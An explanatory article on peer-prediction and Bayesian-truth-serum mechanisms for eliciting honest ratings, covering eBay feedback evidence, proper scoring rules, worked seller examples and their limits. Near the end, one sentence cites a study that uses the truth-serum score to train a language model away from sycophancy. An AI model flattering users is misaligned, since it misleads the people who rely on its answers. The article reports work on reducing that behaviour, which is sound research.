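# Eliciting honest ratings with peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

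## Why do raters misreport, and why is it hard to catch them?

Peer prediction is a family of methods for paying people to report honestly on something that only they have seen. Whoever runs the scheme cannot check the reports against the truth, so they score each report by comparing it with what other people reported about the same thing. The Bayesian truth serum is a closely related method that also asks each participant to predict how the others will answer. Economists and computer scientists have worked on both since the early 2000s, for use in product reviews, expert panels and online marketplaces.

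Much of this work concerns reputation systems. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2000) define a reputation system as one that collects, distributes and aggregates feedback about participants' past behavior. The rater, a person or an AI agent, reports on a counterpart, such as a seller. The center is the operator that gathers the reports and computes any scores or payments. On eBay in 1999, for example, a buyer could give a seller +1, 0 or −1 and add a line of text. eBay displayed the number of distinct users who had praised the seller minus the number who had complained. Buyers paid strangers before seeing the goods, and that number was most of the information they had about the seller.

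A buyer rates a seller after the trade is over, so the rating can't change how that trade went for the buyer. Only later users act on it. False praise sends them to a bad seller, while a false complaint steers them away from a good one, who then loses business. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), the paper that named the peer-prediction method, identifies two resulting problems. One is that too few people rate, because rating takes time and the benefit goes to others. The other is that raters lose nothing by a false report, so even a weak motive can be enough to make them distort a rating.

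### What pulls a report away from the truth

Many people round up their ratings or say nothing out of kindness, because they dislike damaging a stranger's livelihood over a late parcel. Others do the same because they fear the other party might retaliate by leaving a bad rating, making a fuss, or going to court. Chicago Booth's *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles* mentions at least one buyer whom a seller sued over negative feedback. These motives call for different remedies, because anonymity should reassure raters who fear retaliation but won't stop others from inflating their ratings out of kindness.

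Revenge pushes ratings down, sometimes for a counterpart who did nothing wrong except complain first. Bribes push them up, as when a seller offers a refund in exchange for five stars. A rater with a stake in the outcome may push either way. Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas, studying reviews that Yelp's filter had flagged as suspicious, found that restaurants faked reviews both to lift themselves and to hurt competitors. (Raters who collude, or who control several accounts, can do this on a larger scale.)

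Other raters want to save effort and have no particular wish to mislead anyone. Some submit nothing, while others enter a rating without looking at what they are rating, so the rating carries no information. The news site Slashdot gave users points for moderating comments, and its staff noticed ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments. According to Miller and colleagues, the staff called this "vote dumping."

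### Silence and courtesy on eBay

The best early evidence comes from eBay. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, examined 36,233 sales from February 1999. Buyers commented on 51.7% of them, a high rate for unpaid work. Of those comments, 99.1% were positive, 0.3% neutral and 0.6% negative.

A 99.1% satisfaction rate is hard to believe for second-hand goods bought by mail, and the pattern of replies gives some reason to doubt it. Sellers left negative feedback 19.4% of the time after a buyer's neutral or negative comment, compared with 1.2% overall. Sellers also seemed to benefit from giving praise first. When a satisfied seller had already rated the buyer positively, the buyer left a neutral or negative rating in 0.07% of cases, compared with 0.81% when the satisfied seller had waited. Resnick and Zeckhauser concede that neither comparison is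 conclusive. A parcel lost in the post can lead both sides to complain without either retaliating, and sellers who rate early may be better at communicating.

They describe the result as a "High Courtesy Equilibrium." In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by being the only one to change what they do. If nearly every eBay user leaves praise or says nothing, a lone critic stands out, invites criticism in return and gains nothing. So the courtesy can persist even if most users would prefer franker ratings.

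In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) tried to estimate how many unhappy buyers were keeping quiet, using 51,062 rare-coin auctions held on eBay in 2002. They treated silence as data. In their model, a trade leaves each side satisfied, mildly dissatisfied or very dissatisfied, and each side then either reports this truthfully or says nothing. The chance that a side reports depends on the outcome and on what the other side has already posted. These chances imply how often each visible pattern should occur, such as both sides posting positive feedback with the seller first, or neither side posting, which happened in 11.8% of auctions. Dellarocas and Wood looked for the values that best fitted the 25 possible patterns and the dates of the postings.

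An estimated 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% very dissatisfied, yet 99% of the ratings that buyers posted were positive. Mildly dissatisfied buyers account for almost all of the gap. When the seller had not yet posted a rating, mildly dissatisfied buyers reported their experience about 2.6% of the time, compared with 67.7% for satisfied buyers and an estimated 78.6% for very dissatisfied buyers. The last estimate is imprecise because so few buyers were very dissatisfied (the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 97%).

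The order of posting also mattered. Praise from the seller more than tripled the rate at which satisfied buyers then posted, and cut the rate for mildly dissatisfied buyers to roughly a third. But it raised the rate for very dissatisfied buyers about two and a half times. This makes sense if they had feared retaliation, because eBay let each side rate a trade only once, so a seller who had already posted could not respond with a negative rating. Sellers who had had a bad trade posted negative ratings at about five times the rate once the buyer had posted one.

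The estimate that 21% of buyers were unhappy relies on a weak assumption that people either tell the truth or stay silent. If some unhappy buyers posted praise, the real share was probably higher. But some unhappy buyers had misunderstood what they were buying or how eBay worked, so a buyer's unhappiness doesn't prove that the seller was bad.

A cruder check that needs no model supports the same conclusion. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), a post on research by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, reports that eBay's US site handled 44 million transactions in October 2011. Buyers left negative feedback on 0.39% of them but opened formal disputes over 1%. More buyers were willing to open a case with eBay than to criticize the seller in public.

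### Rising scores on a labor platform

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines a large online labor market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. The share of completed jobs with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% over the span of the data. Missing feedback cannot explain this rise, because about 82% of employers left feedback.

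To test whether better work explained the higher ratings, the researchers trained a statistical model on reviews from an early period to predict the number of stars from the employer's written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the model predicted a rise to only 4.25 based on the comments. On that estimate, about two thirds of the rise came from employers lowering their standards. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The true share is larger if the comments also became more flattering for work of the same quality, which seems likely.

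The platform also asked employers for a private rating that workers would never see. About 15% said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Among those who answered "definitely not," 28.4% publicly gave more than four stars. Almost no employers praised a worker privately but criticized them publicly.

Filippas and colleagues put the employer's choice into one inequality. After bad work, an employer gives a good rating anyway when

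$$b \le c\,\Delta w,$$

where $b$ is whatever the employer gets out of telling the truth (a clear conscience, mostly), $\Delta w$ is the pay the worker would lose through a bad rating, and $c$ is the share of that loss that comes back to the employer. Guilt and fear of reprisal both enter through $c$. One uncomfortable implication is that the more a rating matters to the person who receives it, the stronger the temptation to falsify it.

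The platform then ran something close to an experiment on $\Delta w$. In March 2015 it began to publish averages of the formerly private scores, updating a worker's average only after five new scores had come in so that the worker could not tell who had given which score. The private scores began to rise at once, while the tone of the written comments barely changed. The gap between the two widened by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale (8% of a standard deviation). This effect is modest, but fear of retaliation alone can't easily explain it, because workers could not identify who had scored them. The platform had also long withheld each side's public rating until both had rated or the deadline had passed, a common defense against retaliation.

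This is decent evidence for kindness, but I would not call it proof, because workers may have started pressing employers for good private scores once those scores counted. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022), the journal version, makes a weaker claim in its abstract, which refers only to "likely causes."

### Why nobody can check

All of this evidence is about groups of raters. Dellarocas and Wood can estimate that a fifth of buyers were mildly dissatisfied, but they cannot tell whether a particular silent buyer was one of them. A center that wants to reward honest raters has to judge individual reports, so it needs something to compare each report with.

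Some reports can be checked against an outcome, as a weather forecast can be checked against the weather or a stock tip against the share price. Miller and colleagues list the situations where this fails. There may be no fact of the matter, because whether a restaurant is good is partly a question of taste. Only the raters may know the fact, such as how often a car breaks down for its owners. The truth may come out too late to base payments on it. Or the report may help to bring about the outcome. For example, a member of an admissions committee who can veto a candidate will never see a rejection proved wrong. Having other people rate the ratings, as Slashdot did, leaves the same problem, because somebody must then make those raters careful and honest.

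A rater's signal is what they privately observed, for instance that a trade went well or badly. A report is honest if it matches the signal, even when the signal is misleading. If a normally reliable seller botches an order, a buyer who reports the bad trade is being honest, though the report gives a wrong impression of the seller. Reporting satisfaction would be a lie, even though that rating would fit the seller's true quality. Honest mistakes tend to average out over many ratings if raters err independently, but lies that all push ratings in the same direction do not. A rater who never looked at what they are rating has no signal to report.

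### A seller with two possible types

An example makes these ideas exact, with numbers from Miller and colleagues. A seller is either good or poor, with equal odds. Buyers are satisfied 85% of the time with a good seller and 45% of the time with a poor one. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody knows which type this seller is. Beliefs held before observing anything are a prior, and when all raters share them, a common prior. Here the prior chance that the seller is good is 0.5, so the chance that any one buyer is satisfied is

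$$0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.45 = 0.65.$$

Now suppose a buyer has traded and is satisfied. That is more likely with a good seller, so the buyer should revise the prior upward. The revised belief is the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives it as the share of all satisfied buyers who were dealing with a good seller: $0.425 / 0.65$, or about 0.65 (that it resembles the previous figure is a coincidence). The chance that the *next* buyer will be satisfied is then

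$$0.654 \times 0.85 + 0.346 \times 0.45 \approx 0.71.$$

For a dissatisfied buyer, the posterior chance that the seller is good falls to $0.075 / 0.35$, about 0.21, and the same step gives

$$0.214 \times 0.85 + 0.786 \times 0.45 \approx 0.54.$$

A buyer who is satisfied raises their estimate of the probability that the next buyer will be satisfied from 0.65 to 0.71, while a dissatisfied buyer lowers it to 0.54. Even the dissatisfied buyer therefore thinks the next one is more likely than not to be satisfied.

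The example assumes that the seller's quality stays fixed and that buyers' experiences are independent of one another given the seller's type. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that real sellers can break the first assumption by behaving well until they have a reputation worth exploiting.

The same numbers show why a single lie is hard to catch. Even if the center learned that the seller was good, a complaint would not prove that the buyer lied, because 15% of a good seller's buyers have an honest reason to complain. Praise for a poor seller would be even weaker evidence of a lie, because 45% of a poor seller's buyers have an honest reason to give it.

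Misreporting also makes ratings less informative for later buyers. If everyone reports honestly, one "satisfied" rating raises a newcomer's expectation from 0.65 to 0.71. If half of the dissatisfied buyers claim to be satisfied, it rises only to about 0.67, and if all of them do, it stays at 0.65 and the rating is worthless. If only some buyers misreport, a long record can make up for much of the bias. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of biased ratings to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions buyers could identify a seller's type with more than 95% probability. Buyers dealing with a seller who has made only three sales don't have such a record to rely on.

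## How can raters be paid for honesty when nobody knows the truth?

Paying buyers when their ratings match, the obvious way to score them against one another, fails in the seller example. Suppose the center pays 1 dollar for each match. A dissatisfied buyer still thinks the next buyer has a 0.54 chance of being satisfied, so falsely reporting "satisfied" earns 54 cents on average, while telling the truth earns 46. A satisfied buyer expects 71 cents from telling the truth. Everyone does best by reporting "satisfied," so later buyers learn nothing from the ratings.

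The problem gets worse as a seller's record improves. After five satisfied ratings in a row, a dissatisfied buyer would put the next buyer's chance of satisfaction at 0.80. Miller and colleagues compare this to herding, in which people follow the crowd and keep what they know to themselves. Later buyers would learn a lot from a first complaint about a well-regarded seller, but under this scheme making that complaint costs the dissatisfied buyer money.

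Agreement payments do work in some settings. *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback* (Jurca and Faltings, 2006) gives the example of a plumber who is good with probability 0.8. A good plumber does satisfactory work 90% of the time and a bad one 20%. A customer who gets bad work estimates only a 43% chance that the next customer will get satisfactory work, so reporting the bad work is also the best way to match the next report. In general, with two possible reports, paying for matches is safe only if, whichever experience a rater has, the next person is then more likely to have the same experience than the other one. Agreement payments can also work for rankings. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) proposes paying raters according to how many pairs of items they put in the same order as another rater, and proves that honesty is optimal under a broad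 class of models of how rankings arise.

### Paying for a forecast

Miller and colleagues use a buyer's report to forecast what another buyer will report, and pay the first buyer according to how accurate the forecast is. This requires a way to pay for forecasts.

It is tempting to pay forecasters the probability they gave to whatever then happened. But *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes the next buyer has a 0.54 chance of being satisfied, and who states a probability $p$, expects to earn $0.54p + 0.46(1-p)$. That rises with $p$, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. Paying the logarithm of the probability removes the problem. The expected payment becomes

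$$0.54 \ln p + 0.46 \ln (1-p),$$

which has its maximum at exactly $p = 0.54$.

A payment rule is a proper scoring rule if forecasters maximize their expected payment by stating their true beliefs. It is strictly proper if any other forecast earns less on average. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, and let the sums run over all possible outcomes $j$. The three best-known rules are:

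- logarithmic: $\ln p_k$
- quadratic: $2p_k - \sum_j p_j^2$
- spherical: $p_k \big/ \sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}$

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the quadratic rule to Brier in 1950, the logarithmic rule to Good in 1952 and the spherical rule to work in psychology in 1964. A strictly proper rule stays strictly proper if the center multiplies every payment by the same positive number or adds the same constant to each.

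### From a rating to a payment

In the peer-prediction method, buyers never state a probability. The procedure has four steps:

1. The center picks another buyer of the same seller as the reference rater.
2. The buyer reports "satisfied" or "dissatisfied."
3. The center combines this report with the common prior, using Bayes' rule, to forecast the reference rater's report. The forecast is a 71% chance of "satisfied" if the buyer reported satisfaction and 54% if not.
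4. When the reference rater reports, the center scores the forecast with a strictly proper rule and pays the buyer the score.

The buyer in effect chooses which of two forecasts the center will score. A dissatisfied buyer believes the 54% forecast, and the center uses it only if the buyer reports honestly. The buyer has to trust the center to apply Bayes' rule correctly, but doesn't need to know the rule.

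This works only if different signals lead a rater to different beliefs about the reference rater's signal, a condition Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. It holds in the seller example because the two beliefs, 0.71 and 0.54, differ. Miller and colleagues show that when types of product differ in how often they satisfy buyers, two signals produce identical beliefs only by coincidence, and almost any small change in the prior would make those beliefs differ.

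The proof that honesty is an equilibrium is short. Write $P(k \mid s)$ for the probability that the reference rater saw signal $k$, given that the rater saw $s$. Assume that the reference rater reports honestly. A rater who saw $s$ and reports $a$ then expects to earn

$$V(a \mid s) = \sum_k P(k \mid s)\, R\big(k, P(\cdot \mid a)\big),$$

where $R$ is the scoring rule, applied to outcome $k$ and to the forecast that the center derives from $a$. Because $R$ is strictly proper, this sum is largest only when the forecast equals the rater's true belief $P(\cdot \mid s)$. By stochastic relevance, no report except $a = s$ produces that forecast. So honesty is the only best response to honesty. The same argument applies to every rater, which makes honest reporting by everyone a strict equilibrium: anyone who deviates alone loses money on average.

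With the logarithmic rule, the expected loss from lying is

$$V(s \mid s) - V(a \mid s) = \sum_k P(k \mid s) \ln \frac{P(k \mid s)}{P(k \mid a)}.$$

This is positive whenever the two forecasts differ, because $\ln x$ is less than $x - 1$ for every positive $x$ except 1.

The proof assumes that the reference rater is honest. It doesn't rule out other equilibria, and *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that some of them may pay raters more than honesty does.

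### The seller example in numbers

To three decimal places, the center's forecast that the reference rater will report "satisfied" is 0.712 after a satisfied report and 0.536 after a dissatisfied one. The logarithmic scores are:

| Buyer's report | Reference rater reports "satisfied" | Reference rater reports "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" | $\ln 0.712 = -0.340$ | $\ln 0.288 = -1.243$ |
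| "Dissatisfied" | $\ln 0.536 = -0.624$ | $\ln 0.464 = -0.767$ |

A dissatisfied buyer who reports honestly expects

$$0.536 \times (-0.624) + 0.464 \times (-0.767) \approx -0.69,$$

while one who claims to be satisfied expects

$$0.536 \times (-0.340) + 0.464 \times (-1.243) \approx -0.76.$$

Honesty is better by 0.069. For a satisfied buyer the figures are −0.60 for the truth and −0.67 for a lie. (Readers who check these against the 2004 draft by Miller and colleagues will find 0.71 misprinted as 0.51 in one place, and −0.75 where the unrounded figures give −0.76.)

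Oddly, a buyer who complains scores better in the table if the next buyer is satisfied. Even after the complaint, the center forecasts a 54% chance of satisfaction, so a satisfied buyer is still the more likely outcome.

### How large must the payments be?

An advantage of 0.069 of a cent means little, but the center can multiply all the scores by a scale factor, which multiplies the loss from lying by the same amount. Suppose that hiding a bad trade is worth 5 dollars to the buyer, perhaps because the seller offers a refund for praise. Honesty pays only if the scale exceeds $5/0.0689$, or about 73. At that scale, a buyer who reports "satisfied" receives about 65 dollars more if the next buyer agrees than if not. A 50-dollar bribe would require payments ten times as large, which makes the most important ratings the most expensive to keep honest.

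The choice of rule makes little difference once the center has scaled the payments. These are the figures for a dissatisfied buyer with 5 dollars to gain from lying:

| Rule | Expected score if honest | Expected score if lying | Scale needed | Swing in payment for "satisfied," in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.691 | −0.760 | 72.5 | 65.5 |
| Quadratic | 0.503 | 0.441 | 80.9 | 68.4 |
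| Spherical | 0.709 | 0.671 | 131.6 | 72.5 |

Miller and colleagues find that none of the three scoring rules is clearly best. When signals follow a normal distribution, the logarithmic rule produces payments that vary least for a given level of effort. But its penalty grows without limit as the forecast probability of the actual outcome approaches zero, so it is a poor choice where very unlikely reports can occur.

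Scaling up the payments can also motivate raters to put in effort. If a rater would have to spend a dollar's worth of time inspecting a delivery, the scale must be large enough to make that worthwhile. A rater who doesn't look does best by reporting "satisfied," with an expected logarithmic score of −0.656. Looking and then reporting honestly raises that to −0.632, so the scale must exceed about 41. The gain is small because a rater who doesn't look loses only in the 35% of cases where looking would have revealed a problem. Raters can often choose how carefully to look, and higher payments make them more careful, so a center that raises the scale to overcome bribes may end up paying for more effort than it wants.

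### Cheaper ways to get the same honesty

Logarithmic scores are always negative, so the center must add a constant to pay raters instead of fining them. In the 5-dollar case, adding about 90 dollars makes the worst payment zero. The average payment is then 44 dollars per rating, which is a lot to spend to overcome a 5-dollar temptation.

Much of that spending is unnecessary. A buyer can't influence what the reference rater reports, so the center can subtract any amount that depends only on that report without changing the buyer's incentives. Subtracting as much as possible leaves a payment of 20.59 dollars when both report satisfaction, 34.53 dollars when both report dissatisfaction, and nothing when they disagree. The average payment falls to about 15 dollars.

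In this form, the method pays raters for agreeing, but it pays more when they agree on a complaint. Let $a$ be the prize when both report satisfaction and $b$ the prize when both report dissatisfaction. A dissatisfied buyer prefers to tell the truth if $0.464\,b > 0.536\,a$, and a satisfied buyer does if $0.712\,a > 0.288\,b$. Both are honest when $b$ is between about 1.15 and 2.47 times $a$. Plain agreement payments set $b$ equal to $a$, which is just below that range.

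Jurca and Faltings drop the scoring rule and use a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly, to find the cheapest payments that keep everyone honest. In the seller example, the solution pays about 8.20 dollars for agreeing on satisfaction and 20.23 dollars for agreeing on dissatisfaction (plus a few cents to break ties), at an average cost of about 7 dollars.

In the paper's plumber example, a customer gains 6% of the job's price from a false complaint and 2% from false praise, and filing a report costs 1%. The cheapest scheme pays 8.6% of the price when both customers report good work and 10% when both report bad work. (The paper prints the 10% beside a mismatch, but only a match satisfies its conditions.) The average payment is 7% of the price, compared with 17% to 22% for the three scoring rules. Across 2,000 randomly generated settings, scoring rules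 cost two to three times as much as the cheapest payments.

Comparing each report with those of several reference raters saves more, about 25% on average in settings with two signals. Jurca and Faltings also propose not publishing any report that looks likely to be false, given the reports around it and what the rater could gain by lying. This makes lying less valuable, so a smaller payment can prevent it, but it also discards some honest reports.

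There is a limit to these savings. Write $g_s$ and $g_d$ for the chance that a satisfied and a dissatisfied buyer give the next buyer of being satisfied, and $\Delta$ for the gain from hiding a bad trade. The two honesty conditions are

$$(1-g_d)\,b - g_d\,a > \Delta \quad\text{and}\quad g_s\,a - (1-g_s)\,b > 0,$$

and adding them gives

$$a + b > \frac{\Delta}{g_s - g_d}.$$

For a gain of 5 dollars from lying, the two prizes must add up to at least 28 dollars. After five satisfied ratings in a row, one more experience hardly changes buyers' beliefs. They are 0.84 and 0.80, so the prizes must total about 113 dollars. Jurca and Faltings observe that a false report also gains a rater less once a seller has a long record, so the cost of preventing lies may rise or fall. Either way, they recommend that the center stop collecting feedback once buyers' beliefs are precise enough.

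### Who pays, and in what order?

With at least three raters, the center can balance its budget by charging each rater the score that another rater earns. It must choose the pairs so that no rater's report affects the score they fund. This preserves the incentives, but raters as a group earn nothing, so the scheme can't compensate the average rater for their time. Raters who know that their signals are less precise than other people's should expect to lose. Miller and colleagues suggest collecting a deposit so that raters can't walk away from a loss. The problem is smaller if the scores are only points on a website.

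Raters can also report one after another, which lets later buyers use earlier ratings. The center updates the shared beliefs after each report and scores each rater against the next one. But the last rater has no successor and so no reason to be honest. The second-to-last rater then has no reliable reference, and the problem can spread back through all the earlier raters. To prevent this, the center can score the last three raters in a ring. With ten raters, it scores rater 8 against 9, 9 against 10 and 10 against 8, and keeps their reports secret until all three are in.

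### Raters who dislike risk or have different tastes

So far we have assumed that raters care only about their average payment, but the payments are a gamble. In the version with a 5-dollar temptation and an average cost of 44 dollars, an honest satisfied buyer receives 65.50 dollars with probability 0.71 and nothing otherwise. If the same buyer falsely complains, the payment is at least 34.50 dollars. The lie costs less than 5 dollars on average, so a cautious buyer might well choose it for the guaranteed payment.

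If the center knows how raters value money, it can adjust the payments to match. If it doesn't, it can pay in lottery tickets, so that a higher score means a better chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the prize will try to maximize that chance, however much they dislike risk. Miller and colleagues report that experiments support this approach, though imperfectly. They also suggest averaging the score over several reference raters. This reduces the effect of drawing an unusual rater, but it can't remove the uncertainty about whether the seller is good.

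*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) sets a stricter standard: for every possible score, honesty must give a rater at least as good a chance of exceeding it as any other strategy does. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever their attitude to risk. The logarithmic payments above don't meet this standard, because a dissatisfied buyer can get the $65.50 payment only by lying. Yu's scheme for rankings meets it under the models the scheme covers.

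Peer prediction requires more modeling when raters differ in taste. A harsh rater's complaint is weaker evidence of what the next buyer will think than a lenient rater's, and a fan of action films may dislike a romantic comedy that its intended audience enjoys. The center therefore needs to estimate what kind of rater each person is and make a separate forecast for each pair of raters. Miller and colleagues suggest adapting the recommender systems that already predict how a user will rate a film.

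### What the center has to know

The center computes its forecasts from the common prior and from the rates at which good and poor sellers satisfy buyers. If these inputs are wrong, the payments can reward lies. Suppose that buyers think a seller is equally likely to be good or poor, but the center is 90% sure that the seller is good. It then forecasts an 83% chance of satisfaction after a satisfied report and 73% after a dissatisfied one. A satisfied buyer, who believes the chance is 71%, expects a higher payment from the 73% forecast. A dissatisfied buyer does too, so every buyer reports "dissatisfied."

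Miller and colleagues propose estimating the inputs from past ratings. But a center that assumed eBay's 99% positive ratings were accurate would badly underestimate how often traders are dissatisfied. Other methods, including the Bayesian truth serum, do not require the center to know the prior.

Raters may also know things the center doesn't. With the logarithmic payments above, a buyer expects to earn more by reporting "satisfied" only if they think the next buyer's chance of satisfaction is above about 0.63. A satisfied buyer normally puts that chance at 0.71, but one who has also heard that the seller's best employee just quit might put it at 0.55. That buyer expects to earn more by reporting "dissatisfied", even though their own trade went well.

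Miller and colleagues describe a similar problem on a review panel. An economist who can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal may shade their own rating toward that guess. Miller and colleagues recommend asking raters to report such knowledge separately. Panelists could, for example, rate a proposal once from the perspective of each discipline. They also recommend asking for raters' prior beliefs before they see the product. These steps help only if the center asks the right questions. In *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments*, Jurca and Faltings look instead for the cheapest payments that still work when raters have some private information.

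A more ordinary difficulty is getting raters to trust the system. Few will check the proof, and some honest ones will lose money by chance and blame their honesty. Miller and colleagues suggest that outside experts or auditors vouch for the system.

### When one buyer's experience is no guide to the next

The method works better for rating products than for rating sellers. Two people who buy the same model of camera get much the same thing, so one person's experience is evidence about the other's. A seller on eBay decides each time whether to ship the goods as described, so one buyer's experience may be a poor guide to the next buyer's.

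Witkowski (2012), in *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, proves that no payments based on the other buyer's report can make honesty strictly optimal when all sellers are equally capable, cheat when it pays, and do so at rates that everyone can work out. Under these conditions, a buyer who receives a bad parcel learns nothing new about the seller, since everyone already expected some cheating. Satisfied and dissatisfied buyers therefore hold the same beliefs about the next buyer, so $g_s - g_d$ is zero and no finite prizes can satisfy the inequality above.

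Honesty becomes possible again if buyers think there is some chance, however small, that the seller always cooperates. A good trade then slightly raises a buyer's estimate of that chance. But if the chance is small, the payments must be large. Suppose that 1% of sellers always cooperate and satisfy 85% of their buyers, while the rest satisfy 45%. To offset a gain of 5 dollars, the two prizes would have to total about 780 dollars.

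*Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) proposes a different mechanism, in which the seller can admit a failure and refund the buyer before the center asks for feedback. If future business is valuable enough, there is an equilibrium in which the seller always makes an effort and refunds buyers whose service went wrong anyway. But buyers must return to the market repeatedly, and Witkowski argues that this rules the mechanism out for online auctions.

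A center can also break the connection between a rater's observation and the score by choosing the wrong comparison. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had AI agents design ways to make university grading more honest. One design scored each grader against a prediction computed from grades in other student–course pairs, which was unrelated to what the grader alone had noticed in the student's work. In a test with five students and four courses, a grader who always reported the average expected from the other grades scored −1.130, better than the −1.348 scored by one who followed the supposedly honest strategy. An AI reviewer in the same project caught the error and rejected the design. Scoring each grader against a second grader of the same work could have restored the connection, because both would have seen the same performance.

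## How does the Bayesian truth serum work without knowing what raters believe beforehand?

Peer prediction requires the center, which collects and pays for the ratings, to know the raters' prior beliefs, and it can't learn these from biased past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes add in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* that if past raters were honest without payment, the center doesn't need to pay for honesty.

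Jurca and Faltings (2011) prove in *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions* that the center also can't find payments for ratings that work under every prior. In the seller example, a dissatisfied buyer believes the next buyer has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If buyers had instead started out believing that only 13% of sellers are good, a *satisfied* buyer would arrive at the same 54%. The two buyers hold identical beliefs about everyone else's ratings, so they expect the same payment from any given report. A scheme that leads the dissatisfied buyer to complain therefore leads the satisfied buyer to complain too, even though that complaint is false.

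Jurca and Faltings's scheme does not require every report to be honest. The center publishes a running tally, and raters who think the tally is far off report whatever moves it closer to their beliefs. Some reports are false, but the tally converges on the true distribution of opinions. To make every report honest, the center has to ask raters for more than a rating.

### A rating and a forecast

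In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Dražen Prelec proposed that each rater give an answer and also predict what share of the other raters will give each answer. His lab at MIT has since applied the method to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts.

Let $\bar x_k$ be the share of raters who answer $k$, and $\bar y_k$ the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that share (the number whose logarithm is the average of the forecasts' logarithms). A rater who answers $k$ and forecasts the shares $y_j$ scores

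$$\underbrace{\ln \frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}}_{\text{information score}} + \;\alpha \underbrace{\sum_j \bar x_j \ln \frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}}_{\text{prediction score}},$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers and $\alpha$ is a positive weight that the center chooses.

The prediction score is the logarithmic scoring rule again, applied to the whole crowd's answers. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so raters do best to forecast what they really expect. The information score is positive when an answer is "surprisingly common," meaning that more raters gave it than the crowd forecast. In a large crowd, no single rater can noticeably change the shares, so a rater's answer affects only their information score and their forecast affects only their prediction score.

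### Why honest answers tend to be surprisingly common

A dissatisfied buyer expects 46% of the other buyers to be dissatisfied. The buyer expects that group to forecast a dissatisfied share of 46% and the satisfied 54% to forecast only 29%, which gives an average forecast of about 37%. A satisfied buyer expects 71% of the others to be satisfied and the average forecast of that share to be about 66%. In both cases the expected average forecast is lower than the share the buyer expects, because buyers treat their own experience as evidence about the seller and know that buyers with the opposite experience will have drawn the opposite conclusion.

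These are ordinary averages, and the proof needs logarithms. Let $w$ be the seller's true type. If a large crowd answers honestly, the share giving answer $k$ is $P(k \mid w)$, and a rater who saw $j$ forecasts $P(k \mid j)$. The information score for answering $k$ is then the average, over the other raters' signals $j$, of

$$\ln \frac{P(k \mid w)}{P(k \mid j)} = \ln \frac{P(w \mid j, k)}{P(w \mid j)}.$$

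The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule, provided that buyers' experiences are independent once the type is fixed. The right-hand side is a logarithmic score that measures how much the answer $k$ would improve another rater's forecast of the seller's true type. The logarithmic rule is proper, so raters do best to report the signal they really had. The center never learns the type or computes either probability on the right.

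### The seller example with a large crowd

The information scores depend on which type the seller turns out to be:

| | Good seller | Poor seller |
|---|---|---|
| Share of buyers satisfied | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean forecast of "satisfied" | 0.682 | 0.609 |
| Geometric mean forecast of "dissatisfied" | 0.310 | 0.375 |
| Information score for "satisfied" | +0.220 | −0.302 |
| Information score for "dissatisfied" | −0.725 | +0.384 |

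A dissatisfied buyer puts the chance that the seller is good at 0.214, so an honest complaint earns on average

$$0.214 \times (-0.725) + 0.786 \times 0.384 \approx +0.15,$$

while false praise earns

$$0.214 \times 0.220 + 0.786 \times (-0.302) \approx -0.19.$$

A satisfied buyer, who puts that chance at 0.654, expects +0.04 from the truth and −0.34 from a lie.

The dissatisfied buyer therefore loses 0.34 by lying, compared with 0.07 under peer prediction with the logarithmic rule. To outweigh a $5 gain from lying, the center has to multiply the scores by about 15, instead of the 73 needed under peer prediction. The loss is larger because a large crowd's ratings reveal the seller's type, while a single reference rater's rating is only noisy evidence of it.

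With $\alpha = 1$, the scores of all raters sum to zero whatever they report. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) note this in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, where they use the score to train a language model. At this $\alpha$, an honest satisfied buyer expects to lose about 0.05 overall, and an honest dissatisfied buyer expects to gain 0.09. To keep satisfied buyers from staying away, the center can add a constant to every score or choose a smaller $\alpha$.

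### Where ratings break the assumptions

Prelec's proof assumes that there are many raters, that they have a common prior, and that their signals are correlated only through the answer to the question, here the seller's type. Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, though not the only one.

Buyers who have heard different things about a seller don't share a common prior, and a buyer can then earn more by lying, as under peer prediction. In the example, if everyone else is honest, a buyer earns more by reporting "satisfied" whenever they believe the chance that the seller is good is above about 0.42. A buyer who starts at 0.9 while everyone else starts at 0.5 still believes the chance is 0.71 after a bad trade. That buyer would earn −0.40 on average by complaining honestly and +0.07 by falsely reporting "satisfied".

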